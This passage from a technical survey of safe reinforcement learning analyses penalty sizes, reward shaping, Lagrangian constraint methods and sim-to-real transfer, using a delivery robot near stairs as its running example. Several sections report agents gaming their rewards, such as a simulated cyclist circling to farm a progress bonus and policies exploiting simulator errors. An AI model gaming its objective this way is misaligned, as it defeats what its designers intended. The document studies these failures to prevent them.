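where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy. C, which they call controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, they take the largest difference in that chance from any state, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

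At the fork, D is 1, rewards lie between 0 and 10, and C is 0.02, so the formula gives −500. The proof guarantees that any reward below this leads to a policy with the lowest possible risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any reward above it leads to an unsafe policy, but a penalty of 100 is enough to make the robot's policy safe. The minmax penalty is larger than this robot needs because it has to cover every set of rewards in the range. For example, if the long route earned nothing, the threshold would be a penalty of 490.

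C must also leave out pairs of equally safe policies. Otherwise a second corridor with no risk would make C zero and the penalty infinite, even though a finite penalty would still work.

Calculating D and C requires knowing every policy, so the algorithm approximates the penalty from the agent's value estimates and treats C as 1. At the fork, this gives a penalty of about 10, which is too small to keep the robot off the stairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as accidents lower the value estimates, but here the long route keeps the fork's value from falling.

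**Penalties for predicted risk.** Reward shaping can also penalize the agent before a violation occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions that preceded past violations from those in the agent's experience as a whole. Its output gives an estimate p of the probability that an action leads to a violation, and the agent receives r − λp instead of the original reward r. Training episodes also end early when p exceeds a threshold η.

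Zhang and Guo derive a lower bound on λ by requiring the best unsafe path of H steps to earn less than the worst safe one. They assume that the risk rises in a straight line from its starting value p₀ to 1 along an unsafe path, so it passes η after about T = H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps, rounded down. Counting a penalty of at least λη for each later step gives

λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [η γᵀ (1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)]

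If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 100 and p₀ = 0, then λ must exceed about 5.3 when η = 0.5 and about 18 when η = 0.9. A later warning leaves fewer steps on which to penalize the agent, so each penalty must be larger.

The assumption suits a car that is sliding towards a wall, but not the delivery robot, because the risk beside the stairs is 0.02 and never rises steadily towards 1. If the short route is a single step and η is 0.5, the formula gives λ > 20. At λ = 20, the penalty for the predicted risk is only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and the short route still has a value of 9.4. λ has to be above 90, just as c does when the penalty comes after the fall.

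**An infinite penalty.** Designers might make the penalty as large as possible to avoid these calculations. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy avoids the penalized region with probability 1, provided that its return stays finite. If every policy carries some risk, every return tends to minus infinity, so the limit can't be used to identify the best policy.

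Several common algorithms, including soft actor-critic, give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1 and a penalty of 100, the stairs are worth 7.8 and the other route 8, so the delivery robot takes the stairs on 45% of its trips. Raising the penalty to 500 reduces this to about one trip in 3,600.

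In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, but a large enough one can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so designers can remove the remaining risk by always choosing that action after training. These proofs again assume that actions have no random effects. In experiments, the bonus also made agents keep further from danger, because states near a hazard offer fewer safe actions.

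### Rewards from temporal logic

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier, so a penalty attached to a single state or action cannot express them. For example, *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world based on Minecraft, in which lava is dangerous until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench to build something such as a bridge.

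Logic-based shaping handles such rules with an automaton like the one in the tank's shield. The automaton records whether the agent has found the wood and reached the workbench. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its own position, so it can learn to treat the same lava differently before and after these steps. The agent receives a penalty if the automaton reaches its error state, and the ordinary task reward otherwise. Unlike a shield, this method does not need a model of how the environment behaves, but it must recognize events such as touching lava.

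Omi and colleagues state that if a safe policy exists and the reward for a violation is lower than the task reward, the best policy has the highest possible chance of staying safe. In their proof, every safe path earns the same reward. The delivery robot's routes earn different rewards. With a penalty of 1 for a fall, the short route is worth 9.78, so the robot still takes the stairs. The designer still needs a penalty above 90 to prevent this.

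The threshold disappears if the whole reward comes from the logical formula. Könighofer and colleagues describe methods that turn a formula into a reward so that the trained agent maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the formula requires the robot to deliver its parcel without falling, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the short route has an expected reward of 0.98 and the long route 1, so the robot takes the long one. It would also take a detour of any length to avoid even a tiny risk of falling.

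Discounting can reverse this choice. If the short route takes 10 steps, the long one takes 30 and γ is 0.99, the short route is worth 0.89 and the long one 0.74. The long route is better only if γ is above about 0.999.

### What happens before the policy is optimal

Nearly all these results concern the best policy for a given reward, not the violations that the agent commits on the way to it.

With a penalty of 100, the delivery robot's routes differ in value by only 0.2, and falls are rare, so the robot learns the difference slowly. It needs roughly 16,000 trips past the stairs, with about 320 falls, to be about 95% sure that the short route is worth less than 8. With a penalty of 500, it needs about 200 trips and four falls. A penalty well above the threshold can therefore prevent many falls, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that very large penalties lengthened training in a grid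 world with lava.

A small gap also makes the finished policy less reliable. With a penalty of 100, a robot that takes the stairs every time earns within 0.2 of the best return, so an algorithm could get that close and still produce an unsafe policy. Raising the penalty to 500 ensures that any policy within 0.2 of the best return takes the stairs on at most 2.4% of trips.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further because they only approximate the values and policies in the proofs. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) consider it unclear how to give guarantees for neural network agents that learn without a model of the environment, so they use formal verification to check the trained network's decisions against safety rules.

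An agent with a model can learn about some penalties by predicting violations instead of committing them. Thomas and colleagues proved that their penalty can keep an agent's actions safe even before training ends if two conditions hold. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and some action must still look good enough when the agent assumes the worst state in each set. Their practical algorithm doesn't meet these conditions. It collects its first data by acting randomly in the real environment, and it averages the model's predictions because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

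## How does reward shaping fail?

The guarantees for penalties depend on the designer having made the penalty large enough and the agent having learned how much a violation reduces its reward. In practice, either condition can fail. A bonus for speed or progress can also outweigh the penalty for a crash.

### Penalties of the wrong size

If the penalty is too small, the agent can still earn more reward by behaving dangerously. The delivery robot keeps taking the short route at any penalty below 90. Designers can respond with a very large penalty, but then the agent may stop exploring. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes both problems for an agent that must reach a target among obstacles. Low collision penalties can make the agent move recklessly, and high ones can discourage it from exploring.

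They gave this as the motivation for their method and did not vary the penalty in their experiments, but the rewards in their maze task show how it can happen. The agent gains 10 for reaching the target and loses 10 for hitting a wall or a hole. At each step it also loses 0.01, plus 0.01 times its distance from the target. If it stands still at a distance of 1 for a whole episode of 100 steps, it loses 2. Ignoring the small per-step penalties during an attempt, trying to reach the target is better than standing still if the agent crashes in fewer than 60% of its attempts. With a crash penalty of 1,000, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. An untrained agent crashes far more often than that, so it learns to stand still and never gets the practice it needs to crash less.

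Pham and colleagues trained a neural network to limit the agent's actions, so that safety depends less on the size of the penalty. To produce the training labels, a second policy starts from states the agent has visited whose safety is in doubt, and tries to survive for a set number of steps. The algorithm labels the action that led to the state as safe if the second policy succeeds, and as unsafe if several attempts fail. The network learns limits that separate the safe actions from the unsafe ones, and the agent then executes the permitted action closest to its choice. In a fixed maze, where the labels came from 500 human demonstrations, the agent with learned limits earned more reward than an ordinary one, both from the start and after training. The limits act as a shield learned from experience, but they don't guarantee safety as a shield does. Without demonstrations, the agent has to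 crash to learn the limits, and the designers need a way to put it back into chosen states.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

A penalty has no effect until the agent has received it. If the delivery robot tries the short route 50 times, the chance that it never falls is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it never falls, its estimate for that route is 10, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000,000. If the risk were 0.002 per trip, the chance of 50 trips without a fall would be about 90%. Rarer disasters need larger penalties (the earlier threshold for a risk of 0.002 was 990), but they give the agent fewer chances to receive the penalty.

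One fall may not be enough to keep the robot off the short route either. Many algorithms move each estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. Suppose the fraction is a tenth, the penalty is 500 and the robot's estimate for the short route is 10. A fall lowers the estimate to −41. The robot now prefers the long route, but it still tries the short one occasionally, and each safe trip raises the estimate. After 31 safe trips in a row, the estimate is back above the long route's 8, and the robot prefers the short route again. The chance of 31 safe trips in a row is about 53%, so the robot is more likely than not to return to the short route before it falls again.

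Designers can make better use of each violation by training a network to predict violations and penalizing risky steps before one occurs. Zhang and Guo built their risk classifier because a penalty that appears only at the moment of a violation gives the agent no earlier warning. In four simulated robot environments, their method performed about as well as a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and much better than other methods without such a model.

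Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability Q of a future violation. Their algorithm, SORL, replaces each positive reward r with

(1 − λQ) · r

and gives a fixed penalty for an actual violation. If the critic correctly puts the staircase risk at 0.02 and λ is 10, the robot's reward of 10 for the short route shrinks to 8. With the 2% chance of losing even that, the route is worth 7.84 before any penalty, and the robot takes the long one. SORL also stores violations in a separate memory and keeps training the critic on them, which guards against forgetting.

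On seven simulated robot tasks, SORL caused considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher returns. Its safety proof assumes that violations do not depend on chance, so the proof does not cover the staircase. The method still needs tuning, since one walking robot did better with a bolder setting and another with a more cautious one.

Neither network can detect a danger unlike anything in its data. Zhang and Guo acknowledge that an agent in an unknown environment will inevitably enter unsafe states at first. The 36% of robots that have not fallen in 50 trips have no falls to learn from, unless the designers supply examples of unsafe states in advance.

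### Reward loops

Designers often add a bonus for progress because the agent would otherwise take too long to find the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

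In Klassen's example, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step towards the goal therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps forever collects unlimited reward, so it has no incentive to reach the goal.

Discounting limits the total reward from a loop, but the loop may still be worth more than reaching the goal. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the loop in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent received a bonus of 1 for each move right or down, and γ was 0.99. Stepping right and left forever is worth about 50, while the bonuses from the 40 moves to the goal are worth about 33, so the loop is better unless the reward for reaching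 the goal is more than about 25. Over 100 training episodes, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as it learned to collect the bonus instead.

An agent can also exploit a safety bonus by moving in a loop. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each metre it moves away from the stairs and loses nothing for approaching them. Ten trips of one metre away and back earn it as much as a delivery, so the bonus keeps the robot beside the stairs.

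Potential-based shaping removes such loops because the extra rewards around any closed path cancel, apart from the effect of discounting. In Klassen's example, a step away from the goal now loses 3, so a step forward and a step back lose 2 in total, the same as without shaping. Shaping still guides the agent because a step forward brings more reward than a step back. However, this method removes only the loops that shaping creates. If the task's own reward favors circling, circling remains part of the best policy, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

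According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have gone without this protection and relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited 19 publications on self-driving cars and found that at least 13 used shaping, for example to reward overtaking or penalize lane changes. Of the ten they examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

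Knox and colleagues found no driving agent that circled forever, perhaps because designers notice such obvious failures and adjust the reward. Subtler failures can remain. The designers of one racing agent reported that it did not find the fastest line, partly because their reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track. Similarly, a penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

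### The crash rate a reward allows

Even without loops, a reward can balance progress and safety poorly. Knox and colleagues tested for this by comparing the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten publications, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

The reward for a driving system called CIRL gives a car travelling at 60 km/h 60 points every tenth of a second and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. Less than two tenths of a second of driving therefore makes up for the penalty. On a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 36,000 for arriving safely, 16,900 for crashing halfway (including a further penalty for crossing into the opposite lane) and 0 for staying parked. Arriving safely scores highest because a crash ends the trip and its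 rewards. But if the car cannot drive safely, the reward still favours driving over staying parked.

For the other two rewards, the audit worked out how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let G be the return of each outcome and p the share of trips that succeed. The break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

so

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

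In a task where a car must cross an intersection, the return G is −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for crossing successfully and −10.1 for crashing. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it to distance. At the break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash and drives half a trip before the crash itself:

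distance per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

The intersection trip is about 0.02 km long, so the result is 0.11 km per crash. The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It gives about −31 for success, −120 for staying parked and −2,342 for a crash at the system's average speed. (The audit's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash, but its value of p matches −2,342.) These returns make p 0.9617, so on trips of 40 metres the car can crash about once per kilometre before staying parked earns a higher return. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

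These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they ignore discounting, which most of the agents used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where human crash rates are not a fair standard. These details can't explain such a large gap, but the gap describes the rewards and doesn't measure how often the trained cars crashed.

The same test reveals a weakness in the delivery robot's penalty. A penalty of 100 keeps it off the stairs while the long route is open. If the long route closes and staying parked earns 0, the robot will go out as long as it falls on fewer than one trip in 11, because

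(10/11) × 10 − (1/11) × 100 = 0

To make it stay parked whenever the risk exceeds one fall in 1,000 trips, the penalty would have to be 9,990.

Designers tend to miss such errors because they judge a reward by how the trained agent behaves. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm, training time and roads used to tune it. Knox and colleagues recommend first defining a reward that measures the outcomes people care about, then keeping any shaping separate and reporting both returns.

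A heavy crash penalty might teach a beginner never to drive, as in the maze, but Knox and colleagues argue that designers can avoid this without keeping the penalty low. They suggest starting training from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. Either way, the agent finishes training with the reward its designers intended.

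### Budgets that no fixed penalty selects

When the safety requirement is a budget, there may be no proper value for a fixed penalty. With a budget of one fall per 100 trips, the delivery robot's best policy is the coin toss, but no fixed penalty singles it out. If q is the probability that the robot takes the short route and c is the penalty for a fall, its expected return is

8 + q(1.8 − 0.02c)

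For any given c, this is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end unless c is exactly 90. In that case the line is flat, and nothing steers the robot towards q = 0.5.

When a robot can choose among many speeds or distances from the edge, a fixed penalty may bring it close to its budget. The designer still has to find that penalty, and the right value changes with the task.

The usual solution is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ that the algorithm adjusts during training. Let J_r be the policy's expected return, J_c its expected cost and d the budget. In the form that Zhang and Guo use, the problem becomes

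min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of [J_r − λ(J_c − d)]

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the reward r − λc, where c is now the cost of the action just taken, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c − d)}

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while the agent is under it.

The agent commits violations while λ is still rising. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot makes 100 trips between updates. It takes the short route every time, so its expected cost per trip is 0.02 and each update raises λ by 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1. λ reaches 90 after 90 updates, and in those 9,000 trips the robot falls about 180 times, twice as often as the budget allows.

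After that, λ tends to oscillate, because the policy takes time to respond. If the robot needs another 50 updates to switch to the long route, λ reaches 140 before it does. Then λ falls by 1 per update, passes 90, and is down to 40 by the time the robot switches back. From then on, the robot alternates between 10,000 trips past the stairs, with about 200 falls, and 10,000 trips on the long route, with none. Over a whole cycle, it meets the budget exactly. But whenever the designers stop training, they get a robot that either always goes past the stairs or always takes the long route.

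Slower updates give the policy more time to keep up, but they also prolong the early period in which the penalty is too low. PID Lagrangian methods, named after a standard controller in engineering, instead set the penalty from three terms:

λ = max{0, K_P · (excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)}

The excess is J_c − d, and the designer has to tune the three K values. The ordinary update uses only the middle term. The first term responds immediately to the present excess, and the last responds to a rising cost before it reaches the budget. If the robot adjusts q gradually, the first term acts like friction on a pendulum and can let it settle near the coin toss.

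### Multipliers when no violation is acceptable

With a cost budget of zero, the ordinary update can never lower the penalty multiplier λ, since costs are never negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the starting value of λ. A low value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently over-cautious. Every accident also raises λ permanently, including accidents early in training that a more skilled agent would avoid.

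Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, has no multiplier. Each update may change the policy only by a limited amount. The algorithm first estimates the largest reduction in cost that such a change could achieve, then requires a fixed fraction β of it:

J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) − β · (largest possible reduction)

Within that limit, it increases the reward as much as it can. With β = 1, this is essentially constrained policy optimization, which only tries to lower the cost while the policy exceeds its budget. Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75 for every task. They prove that for a finite MDP and any β between 0 and 1, an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and guarantees only small local improvements.

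They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of zero. Each result is an average over five training runs of 20 million steps. The table shows a simple robot called Point that must reach goals among hazards and a one-legged robot that must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit. "Safe reward" counts any episode with a violation as zero:

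| Algorithm | Goals: safe reward | Goals: episodes without a violation | Hopping: safe reward | Hopping: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% | 510 | 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | 72 | 60% |
| PID Lagrangian | −1.8 | 81% | 860 | 84% |
| Constrained policy optimization | −1.3 | 86% | 880 | 100% |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 860 | 100% |

On the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a fair reward but violated the safety constraints in more than half of its episodes. The PID version and constrained policy optimization were safer but earned negative rewards, so they made no useful progress. SB-TRPO earned the highest reward of the five algorithms and violated the constraints in about one episode in three. The other algorithms ran mostly with their library's default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap, though the need for such tuning is one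 of the weaknesses of multipliers.

Raising the cost limit to 15 did not help the rival algorithms much. On the easier tasks, they used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

SB-TRPO does not directly support a positive budget, so it cannot be set to find the delivery robot's coin toss. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely costs appear in the training data, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use. Their results cover only the finished policies, not safety during training, because they assumed the agent would train in a simulator or another setting where its violations do no harm.

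## What does training in simulation first achieve?

In a simulator, an agent can break every safety rule without hurting anyone. For example, if the penalty for a fall is 200, the delivery robot needs roughly 480 trips past the stairs, with about 10 falls, to be 95% sure that the short route is worth less than the long one. It can make all of these trips in the simulator.

Simulation also saves time. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) taught a robot arm to push a puck using about 100 million simulated steps, which took about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The real arm would have had to move for more than six weeks without a break to complete as many steps.

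Some robots can learn to walk without a simulator. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a small four-legged robot sturdy enough to learn from scratch in about an hour of real practice. Pretraining in simulation matters most for robots that such practice would damage, or that work near people.

### From the simulator to the robot

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give a general recipe:

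1. Build a simulator that contains everything relevant to the task.
2. Make it match the real system as closely as possible.
3. Choose a training method that can cope with the remaining differences.
4. Train the policy in simulation, ideally in thousands of copies at once.
5. Run the policy on the real system.
6. Adjust the simulator to fit what happened, and train again.

The second step usually involves calibration, which engineers call system identification. They compare how the real and simulated robots move, then adjust simulator settings such as mass, friction and delay until the movements match. If no settings produce a match, they can train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions. Calibration takes a lot of work, and Morgenstein (2026) warns in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that the results for one simulator may not carry over to another.

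Even a well-calibrated simulator differs from the real system, and this remaining difference is called the reality gap. For example, few simulators model the battery, but a drop in its voltage reduces the force the motors can produce. A robot that brakes with its motors may need more room to stop than it did in training. Safety mechanisms can also widen the gap. Engineers often add virtual walls to a real robot but not to its simulator, so the policy was not trained with them. The touchdown robots that received a safety filter only after training had a similar problem.

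Pretraining prevents real violations only during the fourth step. In the fifth step, the policy runs on the real robot, where any unsafe behavior it has learned can cause an accident. Each round of adjustment repeats that risk.

If the robot keeps learning after transfer, it starts exploring again. Even if a perfect simulator has taught the delivery robot to take the long route, its random choices will sometimes send it past the real stairs.

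### A wrong risk at the staircase

With a penalty of 200 and a fall risk of p, the short route is worth

10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

Suppose the simulator puts the risk at 0.005. The short route then appears to be worth 8.95, more than the long route's 8, so the robot learns to prefer it. The true risk is 0.02, which makes the short route worth only 5.8. The robot falls four times as often as predicted, just as it did under a shield with the same wrong estimate. More training in the same simulator would only strengthen this preference.

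The simulator did not have to be exact, because any estimate above about 0.0095 would have led the robot to choose the long route. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a particular policy's reward in simulation and in reality. Here the performance gap is 3.15 for a policy that takes the short route and zero for one that takes the long route. A policy can therefore transfer well from a poor simulator if it avoids the parts that are wrong.

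Continued learning would eventually correct the mistake, but only through real falls. Until the robot first falls, it earns 10 on every trip, which is more than the 8.95 it learned to predict.

### How small errors add up

A simulator's errors have more chances to affect the return when the task is longer. In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved that if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the real environment. They used this result, called the simulation lemma, to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its model of that state.

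The lemma applies equally to costs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its modern form. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the simulator has the costs right, and that it assigns at most a share m of the probability to the wrong next states. Then, for any policy,

|simulated cost − real cost| ≤ γm / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong turn can affect all later costs, and the other because every step brings a new chance of a wrong turn. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. The largest possible total is 100, so an error of 0.1% per step can grow to almost 10% of the maximum.

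Lobel and Parr showed that this formula overstates the error, because it keeps adding new mistakes to runs that have already gone wrong. The exact worst case is

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − m))

which gives 9.0 for the same numbers. The difference is larger for a worse simulator. At m = 0.02, the older formula gives 198, which is more than the maximum of 100, and the exact one gives 66.

The exact bound describes a case that could arise in practice. Suppose the robot waits at a spot that is safe in the simulator. In reality, it has a 0.001 chance at each step of slipping into a state that incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0.

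Choosing a policy in the simulator can double the loss, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. With these numbers, the chosen policy could be up to 18 worse than the best available.

For a violation that can happen only once, the error in its probability over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − m)ᵀ, by the same reasoning. On a 100-step trip with m = 0.001, that is about 0.095, so a delivery robot that never falls in simulation could still fall on almost one real trip in ten. To keep this bound within 0.01, m must be no more than about 0.0001 in every state the robot might visit. It takes about 30,000 repetitions without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that even one action in one state carries a risk that small.

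These are worst cases, and most simulator errors do less harm. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the bound's dependence on the horizon is tight, so improvements have to come from how engineers train the simulator rather than from a better proof.

Checking a simulator one step at a time can be misleading. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested neural networks that predict the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Networks trained to predict a single step did so more accurately than networks trained on their own longer predictions. But after 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, the single-step networks' error was 2.6 times as large as that of the other networks.

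### Policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes

Training steers the policy towards whatever earns the most simulated reward, including behaviour whose reward the simulator overestimates. The policy therefore encounters these errors more often than it would by chance.

Suppose the building has ten short corridors, each with a true fall risk of 0.02. For each corridor, the simulator gives the correct risk with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives 0.005. One mistake is enough to make the robot choose a short corridor, because a corridor that seems to be worth 8.95 beats the long route. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

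Peng and colleagues noted that policies are prone to exploit a simulator's quirks and learn behaviour that is impossible in the real world, and gave this as a reason not to train a policy in a single simulator.

Limiting the movements a policy can command is one way to keep it within the range where the simulator is reliable. The robotic fish simulator in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) uses a simple model of water, fitted to moderate tail strokes, in which a large, slow stroke and a small, fast flutter have the same effect. A policy free to command any movement converged on the flutter, which the fish's motor cannot produce. The researchers never ran that policy on the real fish, so its failure there is a prediction.

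A simulator that is wrong about accidents is more dangerous than one whose errors may only make a fish swim badly. Singh trained simulators on a recording of 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never fell, so they had no example of a fall from which to predict one. When Singh tested policies trained inside them in a separate physics simulator, the policies all fell or stood still. Singh ran no tests on hardware.

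More accurate simulators did not reliably produce better policies. Singh also took a trained simulator published by other researchers and briefly trained 18 copies of it on new data. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of the copies failed, while policies trained in the original had walked.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization makes it harder for a policy to depend on one simulator's mistakes. Designers vary the simulator's settings during training, so the policy has to work across the whole range. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to work by Jakobi in 1997.

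Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude computer-generated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

At the start of each simulated episode, Peng and colleagues drew new random values for physical properties such as the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction and the table's height. They also varied the sensor noise and the delay between actions, for a total of 95 random quantities. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the simulation's current physical properties from the arm's recent motion.

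On the real arm, this policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 of its trials. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of randomization, because the second policy also had no memory. A policy with randomization but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. The choice of what to vary also mattered. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay between actions fixed in training, the success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 29%.

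The objective is an average over the simulators:

maximize over policies: average over settings μ of E[return in simulator μ]

An average can hide a setting in which the policy is unsafe. Suppose the floor by the stairs is dry in nine simulated buildings out of ten, with a fall risk of 0.005, and wet in the tenth, with a risk of 0.02. The short route's average value is

0.9 × 8.95 + 0.1 × 5.8 ≈ 8.6

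which is more than 8, so the robot learns to take the stairs. If the real floor is wet, it falls 20 times in 1,000 trips, although its training included exactly that floor. A policy with memory could do better, but only if the robot can feel that the floor is wet before it reaches the stairs.

The designers could instead train for the worst simulator in the range, an objective that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call a robust MDP. The short route's worst value is 5.8, so the robot takes the long route. When the floor is dry, this gives it 0.95 less per trip than the short route would, and a wider range of simulators would make it even more cautious.

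Neither objective covers a danger that is missing from all the simulators. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that domain randomization offers no safety guarantee on the real system. The paper's Dejavu method and the earlier SPiDR method are designed to provide one.

### Learning safer actions instead of the task

A robot may be able to learn to move without hitting things in a simulator that is too crude for learning a task. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) applies this idea to a two-armed robot on wheels. It uses the simulator to train a set of actions, whereas other methods use it to train a shield.

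Hu and colleagues built each simulated scene in under 20 minutes from ready-made objects, such as a table or a whiteboard. The simulator has no task and no task reward. For 10 million steps, the robot learns a varied set of short movements, with separate controls for things such as the position of its base, the direction of its camera and its contact with the board. A safety term in the reward discourages rough behaviour:

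−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 × [collision] − 0.05 × [excessive force]

Here a is the current command, a_prev is the previous one, and each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The first two terms penalize large and sudden movements.

The robot then learns the task itself in the real world, choosing among the movements it has already learned. Each movement lasts about five seconds, so 50 minutes of practice involves only about 600 choices. If a movement works slightly differently in the real world, the robot can learn to choose another.

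The four tasks were wiping a whiteboard, wiping it with an obstacle in the way, pushing rubbish into a tray and sweeping rubbish into a bag. Hu and colleagues tested each final policy ten times per task and counted violations during the real training:

| Method | Successes in 40 trials | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the robot | 0 | 45 |
| Policy from the simulator, no further learning | 8 | Not counted |
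| Simulator data, then learning on the robot | 9 | 130 |

Four of SLAC's five violations came from the whiteboard task with the obstacle. Most surprisingly, the method in the last row caused almost three times as many violations as learning from scratch, even though it had a simulated version of each task. Pretraining in a poor simulator can evidently make training on the real robot more dangerous, perhaps because the robot moves purposefully towards objects whose behaviour it has learned wrongly.

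The experiment does not show how much of SLAC's advantage comes from the safety term. SLAC also makes fewer decisions and uses a different learning algorithm, and none of the reported component tests was run without the safety term. SLAC keeps its set of movements fixed during the real phase, so the robot cannot learn a task that needs a movement outside the set. The set reflects only the dangers in the simulated scene. If the delivery robot learned its movements in a simulated building without stairs, its training would not discourage movements that could carry it over the edge of a staircase.

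## Can a simulator-trained policy be shown safe before it acts?

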